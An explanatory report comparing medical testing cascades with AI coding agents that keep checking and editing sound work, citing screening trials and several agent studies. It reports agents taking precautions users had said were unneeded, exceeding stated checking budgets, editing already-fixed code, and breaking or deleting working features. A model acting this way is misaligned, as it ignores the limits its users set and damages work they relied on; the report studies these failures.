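# Verification cascades: when extra checking by AI agents causes harm

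## What a verification cascade is

In a verification cascade, a check of sound work leads to a correction that does damage or prompts further checks and corrections. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors have described such cascades since the 1970s. For example, a healthy patient gets a false alarm from a test, which leads to more tests and treatment that harm them. AI systems that write software now spend much of their time checking their own work, which raises the question of whether they cause similar cascades.

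A recent hospital case has all the parts of a verification cascade. *When Numbers Lie* (Zoubi, 2025) describes a 33-year-old woman who came to an emergency department short of breath. A blood test put her haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, at 5 g/dL, where the normal range for a woman is 12 to 16. Little else fitted that result. Her pulse and blood pressure were normal, she was not pale, she had no sign of bleeding, and a month earlier the same test had given 11.2. The team still feared a hidden bleed in the gut, so they gave her two units of red cells and did an urgent endoscopy, which found no source of bleeding. The next morning her haemoglobin was 14.1. Two units of blood usually add about 2 g/dL, so the transfusion could not explain a rise of 9. The first sample turned out to have come from an intravenous line instead of a fresh vein, and fluid in the line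 had probably diluted it.

A cascade can begin with a check that was worth making, and a well-placed further check can end it. A blood count is reasonable to order for a breathless patient, and Zoubi considers the team's actions reasonable given what they knew. The report's main remedy is to test a second sample, from a clean vein, before anyone transfuses blood or performs an endoscopy. The case therefore does not quite support the conclusion that doctors should test less. Other cascades do begin with a needless test. *The Impact of a Laboratory Error on a Patient's Well Being*, another case report, concerns a 77-year-old woman without symptoms who underwent a test that nobody had intended.

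Rang (1972) first named the pattern in *The Ulysses syndrome*, after the hero who met one misadventure after another on his journey home. Aronson (2020) retells Rang's example in *When I Use a Word . . . False positives and the Ulysses syndrome*. A boy falls and hurts his leg. The X-ray shows no injury from the fall, but it does show a patch of abnormal bone. Blood tests find nothing, a surgeon takes a sample of the bone, and a pathologist identifies a minor defect. The boy then slips on the hospital floor, breaks his leg where the biopsy had weakened it, and spends six weeks in plaster.

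The term "cascade" goes back to Mold and Stein's *The cascade effect in the clinical care of patients* (1986). Ganguli's *Curbing Cascades of Care* (2022) describes a healthy man of 30 whose doctor heard a harmless heart murmur at a yearly check-up. An ultrasound scan then suggested high pressure in the arteries of his lungs. He saw a cardiologist and ended up in hospital, where a catheter placed in his heart measured normal pressures. Ganguli points out that such chains are hard to stop because each step looks like a rational response to the one before.

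### The four links

Without the medical details, a cascade has four steps: a check, an alarm or suspicion, a corrective action, and then either damage or another check. That check can raise another alarm and start the sequence again.

An agent is an AI model that works on a task in steps, by running commands, editing files or using other tools. Its scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and a loop to work in. In self-verification, the agent checks its own work by rereading it, recomputing it or running tests. The tendency to check comes partly from the scaffold. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard instructions in mini-SWE-agent, a small open scaffold for coding, include testing edge cases before finishing. SWE-agent, a larger scaffold, adds a review step before the agent can submit.

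In an invented example, a shop's software splits a customer's orders into pages, and a user complains that the last page goes missing. The agent finds the line with the wrong boundary and corrects it. The patch (the set of changes to the code) is right, and the project's tests pass. As an extra check, the agent then writes a script to try some unusual inputs. The script passes in an empty list of orders and expects one blank page back. The function returns no pages, as the rest of the program requires, so the script reports a failure, which is a false alarm. As its corrective action, the agent rewrites the function to return a blank page. The damage is that customers who ordered nothing now get a blank invoice, because the billing module prints one invoice per page. If the agent runs the project's tests again, a billing test fails, and the agent may start altering the billing module too.

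Checking how the billing module uses the function would have shown that the alarm was false, much as a second blood sample would have in the emergency department.

In real runs, researchers use hidden tests, which the agent never sees, to judge whether a patch was right before the agent changed it again. Many of the experiments draw on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks built from real bug reports in Python projects. Each task comes with the fix that human developers accepted and with tests that fail before that fix and pass after it. Yang and colleagues replayed recorded runs command by command and tested each successive patch, so they could see when a patch started passing and whether it later broke. In such work, a "sound" patch is one that passes the hidden tests. It may still be wrong, because some SWE-bench tasks have weak tests that let wrong patches through, as Gloaguen,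 Mündler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate

How much anyone should trust an alarm depends on the check's false alarm rate and on how much of the work was faulty to begin with. Suppose an agent checks a hypothetical set of 1,000 patches, 50 of which are faulty.

| | Check reports a fault | Check passes the patch | Total |
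|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty patches | 40 | 10 (missed errors) | 50 |
| Sound patches | 95 (false alarms) | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The check's sensitivity is the share of faulty patches it flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Its specificity is the share of sound patches it leaves alone, 855 of 950, or 90%. The base rate is the share of patches that are faulty before any check, 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real fault, 40 of 135, or about 30%. The other 95 alarms are false, even though most people would call this a decent check.

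If half the patches in a batch of 1,000 were faulty, the same check would flag 400 of the 500 faulty ones and 50 of the 500 sound ones, so 89% of its alarms would be correct. Aronson gives a medical example in which 1% of 1,000 people have covid and the test wrongly flags 2% of the rest. About 30 people test positive, but only ten of them are infected. An agent that keeps testing a patch that is probably already right has much the same problem, and each further check adds another chance of a false alarm.

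Studies of agents often use other words for these quantities. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), which covers agents that work through a computer's command line, calls sensitivity the "error detection rate" and uses "correct pass rate" for something close to specificity. The match is inexact because some checks neither pass the work nor raise an alarm, for instance when a test script crashes.

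### Neighbouring problems

The literature on AI already uses "cascade" for something nearly opposite. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines "cascading reliability failures" as cases in which one agent passes on an erroneous output and another accepts it as valid. In an experiment on such "error cascades", *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the instructions of the first agent in a team and counted how many agents adopted it. In five of six frameworks all of them did, including in some set-ups with an agent assigned to review the work. An error cascade starts from faulty work and spreads because checks are absent or miss the fault, whereas a verification cascade starts from sound work and needs a check that reports a fault where there is none. The two call for different remedies, since an extra reviewer might catch a spreading error but might also raise a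 false alarm. A verification cascade can also lead to an error cascade, because other agents may accept a bad correction.

Much excess checking does no damage. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) recorded the patch after every step of an agent's run and tested each version afterwards. Depending on the model and benchmark, verification took up 48–63% of the steps after the first correct patch in successful runs. In 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong one. In the rest, the extra steps only used up time and money, or the agent repaired the damage it had done. The 1–8% may include runs that were not verification cascades, because an agent can also break a patch while tidying up, without a check having prompted the change.

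*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a broader scope. It covers any precaution that goes beyond what the available evidence calls for, such as rerunning a full set of tests that the project's own servers will run anyway. It attributes this and several related habits to one mechanism, in which the agent starts or continues an action after the evidence has shown it to be unwarranted. That may well be right, but the category includes needless backup copies, which harm nobody, and this report needs to distinguish those from precautions that make the work worse.

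Over-editing means making a larger change than the fix needs. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) gave models a function with a bug that a one-line change would fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input checks and conversions that no test required. This was not a cascade, because the bug was real and the fix worked, but agents checking the code later would have more to find fault with.

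Verification cascades are harder to distinguish from overdiagnosis. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*, a review of research on doctors and screening, defines overdiagnosis as the detection of a condition that would never have harmed the person if it had stayed undiscovered. The finding is correct, but treating it cannot help. Rang's boy was arguably overdiagnosed, since his bone defect was real. The practical difference is that a repeat test can expose a false alarm, as it did with the haemoglobin, whereas a second X-ray of the boy would only have shown the same defect. The software equivalent is a real flaw in code that no user will ever reach. Hidden tests usually cannot distinguish finding such a flaw from raising a false alarm, because a patch with a harmless flaw passes them and counts as sound. A check that correctly finds the flaw is therefore recorded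 as a false alarm. Some of the false alarms in the agent studies are probably correct findings of harmless flaws.

### Two borderline cases

An agent can edit sound work without any alarm to prompt it. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by taking 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applying the correct fix in advance, and giving the agent the old bug report. The right response was to change nothing except perhaps tests and documentation, but five recent models edited the program code in 35–65% of cases. Some did so after recognising that the bug was already gone. The researchers call this action bias, the tendency to change something when leaving it alone would be right.

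An edit of this sort is not a verification cascade by the definition above, because the check gave the correct result and so did not cause the edit. The stale bug report could also be considered a false alarm, raised by a user instead of a test. That objection seems fair for agents that never tried to reproduce the bug, but it is weaker for agents that knew the bug was gone. These edits still matter to the argument because more accurate checks would not prevent them. The experiment counted any change to program code as a failure, even if it broke nothing, so an unneeded edit did not necessarily do damage.

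In the other borderline case, an agent finds a real fault and removes it by deleting the feature that contained it. The agent's tests pass, but users lose something that mostly worked. *ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents fix several bugs in the same project one after another, includes a milder, related case: in one project, GPT-5.5 fixed the bug it was working on but broke functions that had worked before. The alarm was true in both cases, so they also fall outside the definition. The fault lies in the repair, and a more accurate check would have raised the same alarm. The definition requires that the thing the alarm pointed at was sound, so damage to something else during the repair is not enough.

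### The argument in four premises

The claim that over-checking does to agents' work what over-testing does to patients breaks down into four premises.

1. Agents check their work more than the task needs.
2. Checks of sound work raise false alarms.
3. Agents act on false alarms, or act with no alarm at all.
4. These actions do more harm than the extra checking prevents.

A cascade can happen even if agents never check too much, as the haemoglobin case shows. The premise that they check too much matters because without it, a cascade would be bad luck rather than a reason to check less. Agents can also check too much without causing a cascade, and then the only consequence is a larger bill.

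The comparison of harm with benefit is the most demanding of the four, and examples of ruined patches cannot settle it, however many there are. A little algebra shows what would. Let $b$ be the base rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity of one more check. Let $d$ be the chance that a correction breaks a sound patch, and $r$ the chance that it repairs a faulty one. If the agent acts on every alarm, and a broken patch costs as much as a repaired one gains, the extra check does harm on balance when

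$$(1-b)(1-c)\,d > b\,s\,r.$$

The formula leaves out the resources the check uses and any edits made without an alarm. With the numbers in the table, the left side is $0.095d$ and the right side is $0.04r$. If corrections repair half of the faulty patches that the check catches, the check does net harm once corrections break a little over a fifth of the sound patches it flags. If the base rate were 20% instead of 5%, the check could not do net harm even if corrections broke every sound patch it flagged.

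## What repeated testing does to patients

A healthy person who takes enough medical tests will probably get an abnormal result sooner or later. For many blood tests, laboratories set the normal range to cover 95% of healthy people, so the other 5% fall outside it although nothing is wrong with them. Suppose a healthy patient takes 20 such tests and the results are independent of one another. The chance that all 20 come back normal is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. For $n$ independent tests with specificity $c$, the chance of at least one false alarm is

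$$1-c^{n}.$$

Small changes in specificity greatly affect how many healthy people get a false alarm. If each test wrongly flagged 1% of healthy people instead of 5%, only 18% of healthy people would get at least one false alarm from 20 tests.

Researchers know much less about what follows a false alarm than about how often false alarms happen.

### How false alarms add up

Croswell, Kramer and colleagues (2009), in *Cumulative Incidence of False-Positive Results in Repeated, Multimodal Cancer Screening*, counted false positives across a whole screening programme. They used data from the PLCO trial, which randomly assigned about 155,000 Americans aged 55 to 74 to usual care or to screening for prostate, lung, colorectal and ovarian cancer. They followed 68,436 people in the screening group, who could have up to 14 tests over three years. Clinics offered everyone chest X-rays and sigmoidoscopy,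 which examines the lower bowel through a flexible tube. Men could also have rectal examinations and the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, and women could have an ultrasound scan of the ovaries and the CA-125 blood test for ovarian cancer. A positive result counted as false if the patient was not diagnosed with that cancer within three years.

By the 14th test, the chance of at least one false alarm was 60.4% for men and 48.8% for women. The formula gives 51% for 14 independent tests that each flag 5% of healthy people, which is not far off, but it gets the timing wrong. Croswell and colleagues report in a supplement that men's risk reached 36.7% after four tests, roughly the first day of screening, and rose only to 46.4% after eight. If every test had carried the same independent risk, about 23% of men would have had a false alarm after four. Sigmoidoscopy is probably part of the reason,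 since it caused more false alarms than any other test and clinics usually did it last in a session. The researchers also suggest that some healthy people have a lasting, harmless abnormality that the first round of tests picks up.

When a person has a lasting abnormality, repeats of the same test are not independent. A harmless lump on this year's lung scan will still be there next year, so the number of false alarms depends on how doctors treat a lump they have seen before. *Effects of low dose computed tomography (LDCT) on lung cancer screening*, a review of trials that screened people with CT scans, reports that false alarms in the German LUSI trial fell from 21% of scans in the first round to 4% in the second. In the much larger National Lung Screening Trial in the United States, they stayed at 26–27%. A likely reason is that the German radiologists could dismiss a lump that had not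 grown, while under the American rules it still counted as positive.

The PLCO figures also depend on what counts as false. Prostate cancer can take 5 to 15 years to become apparent after a PSA test first detects it, so some of the "false" PSA results may have been early signs of real disease. In the bowel, doctors disagree about small adenomas, benign growths that sometimes turn into cancer. When Croswell and colleagues counted every adenoma as a true finding, the share of participants with at least one false alarm fell only from 43.1% to 39.5%. Both figures are lower than the 14-test risks because many people skipped tests.

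The largest body of evidence on repeating a single test over many years comes from mammography, X-ray screening for breast cancer. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, analysed almost three million mammograms from 903,495 American women. They estimated that 56.3% of women who had a standard digital mammogram every year for ten years would be called back at least once for a false alarm, compared with 38.1% of women screened every two years. Over the ten years, the chance that a woman without cancer would be recommended a biopsy was 11.7% with yearly screening and 6.7% with screening every two years. The estimates leave out each woman's first mammogram, when false alarms are most common, so a woman just starting screening faces a somewhat higher risk.

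Having a mammogram every two years instead of every year cut the risk of a false recall by only about a third. One reason is that each mammogram was more likely to lead to a false recall when two years had passed since the last one (9.5%) than when one year had (8.2%). Breast tissue made a larger difference than the schedule. Among women in their forties who had a newer, three-dimensional mammogram every year, 31% of those with almost entirely fatty breasts would get a false recall within ten years, compared with 67% of those with extremely dense breasts.

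Norwegian women get far fewer false alarms than American women. *Quality‐adjusted life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening* uses data from Norway's national programme and reports 0.147 false alarms per woman between the ages of 50 and 69. At most 15% of women therefore had at least one, over a period twice as long as the American estimate covers. The main difference is how readily radiologists call women back. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, they recall 10–12% of women per round in the United States, whereas organised European programmes generally aim for about 3–7%.

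Radiologists miss more cancers when the threshold for recall is higher, so the low European figures have a drawback. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists who recall women with less suspicious mammograms find more cancers but also raise more false alarms. Dutch radiologists have traditionally recalled very few women, and a 2005 simulation suggested that they could find a significant number of extra cancers with a limited rise in false alarms.

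Most recalls are false alarms because so few of the women screened have cancer. Ho and colleagues cite a recall rate of 12% for screening mammograms, and 4.4% of the recalled women had cancer. That is about five cancers per 1,000 mammograms, roughly a tenth of the base rate in the earlier example of an agent checking its patches.

### From alarm to procedure

In the PLCO trial, the chance of having an invasive procedure because of a false alarm was 28.5% for men and 22.1% for women after 14 tests. Nearly half of the people expected to have a false alarm could also expect an invasive procedure. Procedures counted as invasive ranged from a simple endoscopy to the removal of an organ, and what happened to a patient depended heavily on which test had raised the alarm. For women, Croswell and colleagues recorded the following:

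| Test | Women with a false alarm | Had a biopsy or similar procedure | Had major surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 5,531 | 93 (1.7%) | 40 (0.7%) |
| Sigmoidoscopy | 5,239 | 3,072 (58.6%) | 7 (0.1%) |
| Ovarian ultrasound | 2,310 | 677 (29.3%) | 874 (37.8%) |
| CA-125 blood test | 888 | 103 (11.6%) | 125 (14.1%) |

Chest X-rays raised more than twice as many false alarms as the ovarian ultrasound but led to about a twentieth as much major surgery. Doctors usually followed up a shadow on the lung with a repeat X-ray or another scan, which can often settle the question. To find out whether an ovary was cancerous, they often opened the abdomen or took the ovary out.

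PLCO was a randomised trial, but these figures are weaker evidence than a randomised comparison because they come only from the screening group. People in the usual-care group had operations too, and the analysis does not subtract them. But trained staff reviewed the medical charts and linked each procedure to a particular positive result, so most of the procedures probably did follow from those results.

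*Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2019) used claims from Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, to compare patients who had an electrocardiogram (ECG) before cataract surgery with patients who did not. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity. Cataract surgery is a low-risk eye operation, and good evidence shows that routine tests beforehand do not make it safer. Of 110,183 cataract patients with no known heart disease, 12,408 had an ECG before the operation. In the next 90 days, 15.9% of those patients had at least one event that could plausibly have followed from the ECG, such as a heart scan or a visit to a cardiologist.

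Many of those events would have happened anyway. Patients without an ECG had 37 events per 100 people over a matched period, compared with 50 per 100 in the ECG group. After adjusting for age, other illnesses, where patients lived and a few other factors, the estimated difference was 10.9 events per 100 patients. It fell to 5.1 when the researchers assumed that any heart test done before the operation was part of preparing for it rather than a response to the ECG. Most of the 10.9 extra events were tests, and 0.33 were treatments, or about one for every 300 patients.

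The extra care cost up to $565 per patient, or about $35 million a year across all of Medicare, ten times the $3.3 million spent on the ECGs themselves. Part of the difference may come from confounding, meaning the two groups differed in ways that affected their later care. A doctor who already had a vague worry about a patient's heart would be more likely both to order an ECG and to follow it up. The ECG group's total medical bills were $1,707 higher per patient, three times the extra spending on heart care, and an ECG seems unlikely to account for all of that. Ganguli and colleagues mention two possible explanations: cascades that spilled over into other kinds of care, and illness that the records did not capture.

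Their follow-up study, *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2020), helps a little with this problem. It covered 75,275 healthy older people who had a yearly check-up under Medicare. About 19% had at least one of three tests that guidelines advise against for people without symptoms: an ECG, a urine test or a thyroid blood test. For each test, the researchers compared the people who had it with everyone else who had a check-up, adjusting for patient characteristics and the other two tests.

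In the following 90 days, people who had an ECG had 6.1 more events per 100 than the comparison group, and people who had a urine test had 5.4 more. People who had a thyroid test had slightly fewer. If the whole effect came from doctors who order more of everything, the thyroid patients should have had extra follow-up too. Confounding is therefore a less convincing explanation for the ECG and urine results, but it is still possible, because a doctor who suspected a heart problem would order an ECG and not a thyroid test. The thyroid result also shows that a needless test does not always set off a measurable cascade.

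The costs were far lower than in the cataract study. Follow-up care added $9.62 per ECG patient and $7.46 per urine-test patient, less than the roughly $23 that an ECG itself cost. The patients were healthier, and the researchers capped the most extreme bills and left out hospital stays, which are so rare and expensive that a handful can swing the average. They estimated extra hospital spending for all three tests together at $41 per patient, with a margin of error from a $50 decrease to a $132 increase. The claims data support the conclusion that some needless tests lead to more care, but they give only a rough idea of the cost.

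### Harm to patients

Insurance claims record what doctors billed for, and needless scans don't always harm the patient. To learn about harm, Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) surveyed 376 American internists, who treat adults outside surgery, for *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*. They asked about cascades that began with an incidental finding, meaning a result that called for action but was unrelated to the reason for the test. Almost all the internists (99.4%) had seen such a cascade, and 86.7% said that cascades had harmed their patients. They most often reported psychological harm (68.4%), the burden of treatment (65.4%) and financial harm (57.5%). Far fewer reported physical harm (15.6%) or a death (0.2%).

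These are percentages of doctors, so they don't measure how often a cascade does harm. A doctor sees hundreds of patients and could answer yes because of a single bad case. In a sample of 376, the 0.2% who reported a death amounts to about one doctor. Fewer than half of the invited doctors took part, and they answered from memory. The researchers point out that doctors may remember upsetting cases best, so the survey may overstate harm and undercount cascades that ended without harm. The survey also covers more than false alarms, because some incidental findings are real disease.

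The doctors' accounts of their most recent cascade are a little more informative, because each doctor had to describe one particular case rather than search a whole career for examples. Of the doctors whose cascade had found nothing important, 86.5% said it had harmed the patient or the doctor, compared with 81.8% of those whose cascade had found something important. "Harm" here includes a doctor's own frustration and wasted time, which partly explains the high percentages. Their similarity suggests that much of the burden comes from going through the cascade, whatever it finds. Only a third of the doctors thought the initial test might have been inappropriate, so most of these cascades began with a test that the doctor still considered reasonable, as in the case of the woman with the diluted blood sample.

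Randomised trials are better evidence of harm, because chance decides who gets the extra checks and the two groups should otherwise be alike. Trials in childbirth have compared more checking with less. During labour, a midwife can listen to the baby's heartbeat at intervals, or a machine can record it continuously. Doctors who see a worrying pattern may conclude that the baby is short of oxygen and deliver it quickly, by caesarean section or with instruments. *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)*, a 2017 review from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, covers 13 trials with more than 37,000 women. Twelve of the trials compared continuous recording with listening at intervals.

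Women on continuous monitoring were 63% more likely to have a caesarean (95% confidence interval 29% to 107%) and 15% more likely to have an instrumental birth. The monitoring also halved the number of newborns who had seizures. Seizures were rare, at about one in 500 births, so this means one or two fewer per 1,000. There was no clear difference in deaths, which occurred in about one in 300 births. The estimate was 14% fewer deaths with continuous monitoring, but the plausible range ran from 41% fewer to 23% more. There was also no clear difference in cerebral palsy. The estimate was of more cases with continuous monitoring, but it was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

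The trials did not label individual alarms as true or false, but many of the extra caesareans were probably responses to false alarms. If most of them had rescued babies from serious danger, deaths or cerebral palsy should probably have fallen. The drop in seizures suggests that some alarms were true. The balance depends on how common caesareans were to begin with, and Cochrane's summary gives no figure for that. If the rate in the listening group was 5%, a 63% increase would mean about 32 more caesareans per 1,000 births, with one or two fewer babies having seizures. The trials did not measure the risks of those operations to the mothers, and researchers still do not know whether preventing the seizures makes any difference later in life.

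Cochrane rates the evidence on seizures as moderate in quality and the evidence on caesareans and deaths as low. Most of the trials took place before 1994, and only two were of high quality. Staff could also see which women were on continuous monitoring, which may have influenced how readily they operated. Even so, these trials are medicine's closest test of the claim that extra checking causes needless intervention, and they deserve more weight than the claims data or the survey. They support the claim but also show a benefit that a study of caesareans alone would have missed.

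### The case for screening

Cascades also find serious disease. About nine in ten doctors in the survey by Ganguli and colleagues had seen a cascade uncover something important that they could treat, and 59% had seen one find a cancer. But 31% of the doctors saw a fruitless cascade at least monthly, while 15% saw a useful one that often. These figures also rely on memory, and doctors are likely to remember a cancer they caught by luck.

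Much better evidence comes from the National Lung Screening Trial, which randomly assigned more than 53,000 current and former heavy smokers to three yearly CT scans or three yearly chest X-rays. Its main report, *Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Low-Dose Computed Tomographic Screening* (2011), found that deaths from lung cancer were 20% lower in the CT group. *Effects of low dose computed tomography (LDCT) on lung cancer screening* reports that 7,191 of the 26,309 people scanned in the first round had an abnormal result, and that 270 of those had lung cancer. The programme saved lives even though more than 96% of these abnormal results were false alarms.

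Breast screening involves a similar trade-off. *Five-Year Absolute Risk–Based and Age-Based Breast Cancer Screening in the US*, a computer modeling study, estimates that a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74 would prevent 6.8 breast cancer deaths per 1,000 women and cause 1,365 false recalls, or about 200 for each death prevented. Many people would accept 200 extra appointments and some anxious weeks to save a life, but they might feel differently if a large share of those recalls led to surgery.

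### Why the number of tests does not settle it

Testing can harm patients or save them, and the number of tests is a poor guide to which will happen. The outcome depends more on how often the test flags healthy people, what share of the people tested are ill, and what doctors do after a positive result.

*The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening* models how frequency and specificity affect false alarms from a test for traces of blood in stool, which people take regularly from age 50 to 74. With a specificity of 98% and a test every two years, about 18% of people without bowel tumours get a false alarm at some point. Testing every year raises that to about 30%. Lowering the specificity to 95% while keeping the two-year schedule has a larger effect, raising it from 18% to about 40%.

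The base rate also affects how far doctors can trust an alarm. In NHS-Galleri, a British trial of a blood test for many kinds of cancer, people took the same test in three successive rounds. According to *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test*, 58% of the alarms were right in the first round, 50% in the second and 46% in the third, presumably because the first round had found many of the existing cancers and fewer people had one in later rounds. Some of the false alarms may have been correct but early, since 18% of the people with a false alarm in the first round were diagnosed with cancer during the next two rounds. Screening programmes can make use of the base rate by testing the people most likely to be ill. In the breast cancer models, one plan gave mammograms every year to women at higher risk, every two years to women at average risk and never to women at low risk. Compared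 with testing everyone every two years, it prevented slightly more deaths (7.2 per 1,000 women instead of 6.8) with 8% fewer false recalls.

The follow-up to false alarms can matter more than their number. *Age-Based Screening for Lung Cancer Surveillance in the US* estimates the yearly effects of nationwide screening. In its models, lung screening produces 3.3 million false alarms and about 1,000 complications from invasive procedures, while bowel screening produces 2.1 million false alarms and about 3,200 complications. Doctors follow up a larger share of the bowel alarms with a procedure, usually the removal of a polyp, which may prevent a cancer. For breast screening, the models' figure of 33,000 biopsies from 3.3 million false alarms, or 1 per 100, looks too low. In the data of Ho and colleagues, there were about 13 false biopsy recommendations for every 100 false recalls.

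The PLCO figures illustrate how much the response to a false alarm matters. If the 200 false recalls for each life saved by mammography led to major surgery as often as false alarms from the ovarian ultrasound did, there would be about 76 needless operations for each life saved, even though the number of tests and false alarms would be the same.

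## How much agents over-check, and why

Runs recorded by Cim, Topcu and Kandemir show that agents often keep checking after their work is correct. Those checks may still have been needed, because the agents could not know that their patch was already right. To call a check unnecessary, a researcher has to show that the agent already had enough information to stop.

### Deciding that a check is unneeded

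Luo and colleagues designed ParanoiaEval to do this. They wrote 200 pairs of tasks set in 50 open-source projects. The two tasks in a pair differ in only one fact, which determines whether a particular precaution makes sense. In one pair, the agent has to replace an old expression with a Python function that exists only from version 3.10 onwards. In the first task, the project supports only Python 3.10 and later, so a fallback for older versions is pointless. In the second, a note in the file says that another tool copies this code and still runs on Python 3.8, so a fallback is sensible.

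The deciding fact is always a statement about the world and never an instruction such as "do not add checks", so the agent has to work out what follows from it. It can make a precaution pointless in one of four ways:

- The failure cannot happen.
- Someone or something else is responsible for catching it, such as a server that tests every change.
- The user has stated how much checking or other work is enough.
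- The user has already accepted the risk.

Eight models each attempted both versions of every task three times, for a total of 9,600 runs. Four were Anthropic models working in Claude Code, the company's own scaffold, and four were OpenAI models working in Codex. For each task, experts wrote an answer card listing the minimum work required and the precautions that would be excessive. An AI judge compared each run with the card and agreed with human labels in 96.5% of 200 test cases.

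Even when agents had the fact that showed a precaution was unneeded, they took it in 24.2% of runs on average, ranging from 11.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 58.7% for Claude Opus 5. The average was 48.4% when the fact was missing, so the agents did respond to it. Models that completed more of the tasks were no better at skipping unneeded precautions.

These figures cover every kind of precaution, including fallbacks and requests for the user to confirm a decision. The tasks closest to over-checking are those in which the user states how much is enough, for instance by saying that one test file "is all that is needed", though some of these tasks limit other things, such as the length of a report. Agents exceeded the limit in 26.4% of runs on average, with a range of 15.3% to 56.0% depending on the model. When the researchers left the limit out of the instructions, agents exceeded it in 78.5%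 of runs, but this was not a violation because the agents had not been told of the limit.

One of these pairs shows how a broader check can produce irrelevant alarms. The user asked GPT-5.6 Terra whether a project's tests passed. When the request named one test file, the agent ran it, saw 69 tests pass and reported back after 10 seconds. When the request named no file, the agent chose the project's broadest test command, which included optional components that needed a package missing from the machine. The agent reported 86 errors unrelated to the code the user cared about. It changed nothing, so this was not a cascade, but a user or another agent might well have started "fixing" those errors.

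### Who says what is enough

The standard is most convincing when the user has set the limit, and less so when the agent has to infer it from the project's files. For example, even if the project's servers will repeat a full test run, many careful programmers would still do one on their own machine because they would rather find a failure before they submit a change.

Facts about who else was responsible for a check made almost no difference to how often agents took the precaution, which they did in 20.9% of runs with such a fact and 21.8% without it. Luo and colleagues point out that these facts are mostly in the project's files, whereas the user's limits and decisions are in the instructions, so the agents may have been less likely to come across the facts. Some of the precautions may also be a matter of taste.

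A stated fact can also be wrong. The answer cards rely on the project's documentation being accurate, which is reasonable in a controlled experiment but less safe in a real project with old notes and abandoned settings. The team that treated the woman with the diluted blood sample, for example, would have done better to doubt a result the laboratory had already reported.

The researchers asked 20 experienced developers to rate 800 runs, all of which had completed the task, on a five-point scale. Runs with an unneeded precaution scored 2.58 and the others 3.85. Developers would have accepted the work unchanged in 38% of cases with an unneeded precaution and 78% without one. But alongside each run they saw the fact that determined whether the precaution was needed, and they were told to consider running time, maintainability and the corrections they would have to make. The ratings are therefore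 good evidence that developers dislike precautions they know to be pointless, but weaker evidence about developers who have not just read that fact.

### Rechecks in mathematical reasoning

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined what checks achieved when four reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, worked on competition mathematics problems. The study used GPT-5 to identify the steps in which a model examined its own reasoning, and these often made up a third or more of the total. Many were rechecks of a result the model already had. Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result.

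Reflection was also most frequent on the easier problems, where the models had less reason to doubt themselves. That suggests over-checking, but the 85–95% figure needs careful interpretation because the labelling instructions put a recheck in the same category whether it confirmed a correct result, reaffirmed a wrong one or overlooked an error. Some of the "confirmations" were therefore missed errors, which are a reason for better checks rather than fewer. And if 5–15% of rechecks fix a mistake, that is a high yield by medical standards, since a screening mammogram finds a cancer in about one woman in 200.

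Long and colleagues then tried to remove only the useless rechecks. They first collected about 10,000 earlier rechecks by the same model and labelled each by whether it had corrected anything. While the model worked on a new problem, a small classifier flagged sentences that began a recheck. For each one, the system looked up the 30 most similar cases in the collection. If more than 80% of those had been useless, it inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, such as "This result does not require further checking", and the model usually moved on. When the inserted sentence was a weaker one, "No need to check", the model sometimes started the same recheck again and again.

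The selective method shortened the reasoning by 8–9% on average and by 16.8% at best. The paper's abstract gives a reduction of up to 20.3%, but in the results table that figure is for a version that suppressed every recheck. Average accuracy rose by about half a point for two models and fell by 0.9 points for the third, changes small enough to be due to chance.

Suppressing every recheck better tests whether rechecking does harm. It shortened the reasoning by 11–13% but lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points. If rechecks had introduced more errors than they corrected, suppressing them should have raised accuracy. Part of the drop may come from the interruption itself, which sometimes inserted a confirmation of a wrong result. Still, the rechecks seem to have done more good than harm on these problems, even though most of them changed nothing.

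### Agents with and without a checking budget

Mathematical reasoning involves no files to damage or test suites to run. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured over-checking in coding agents more directly, on 48 small tasks from four projects. Hanjun Luo is the lead author of both this study and ParanoiaEval. In some tasks, the agent had to run a test and report the result. In others, it had to add an entry to a list and confirm that nothing had broken.

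Each task came in two versions, one with a stated checking budget (for instance, just run a certain test file once) and one without. Fixed rules determined whether the agent had checked too much. With a budget, any extra check counted. Without one, the rules allowed at least two test runs, but running the project's full test suite still counted as too much. The table shows the share of agent runs that broke these rules. Its last two columns split the no-budget figure into runs that included the full suite and runs with only other excess checks, such as repeated tests.

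| Model | Budget stated | No budget stated | Full suite | Other excess only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.6% | 64.0% | 49.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.7% | 78.5% | 52.9% | 25.7% |
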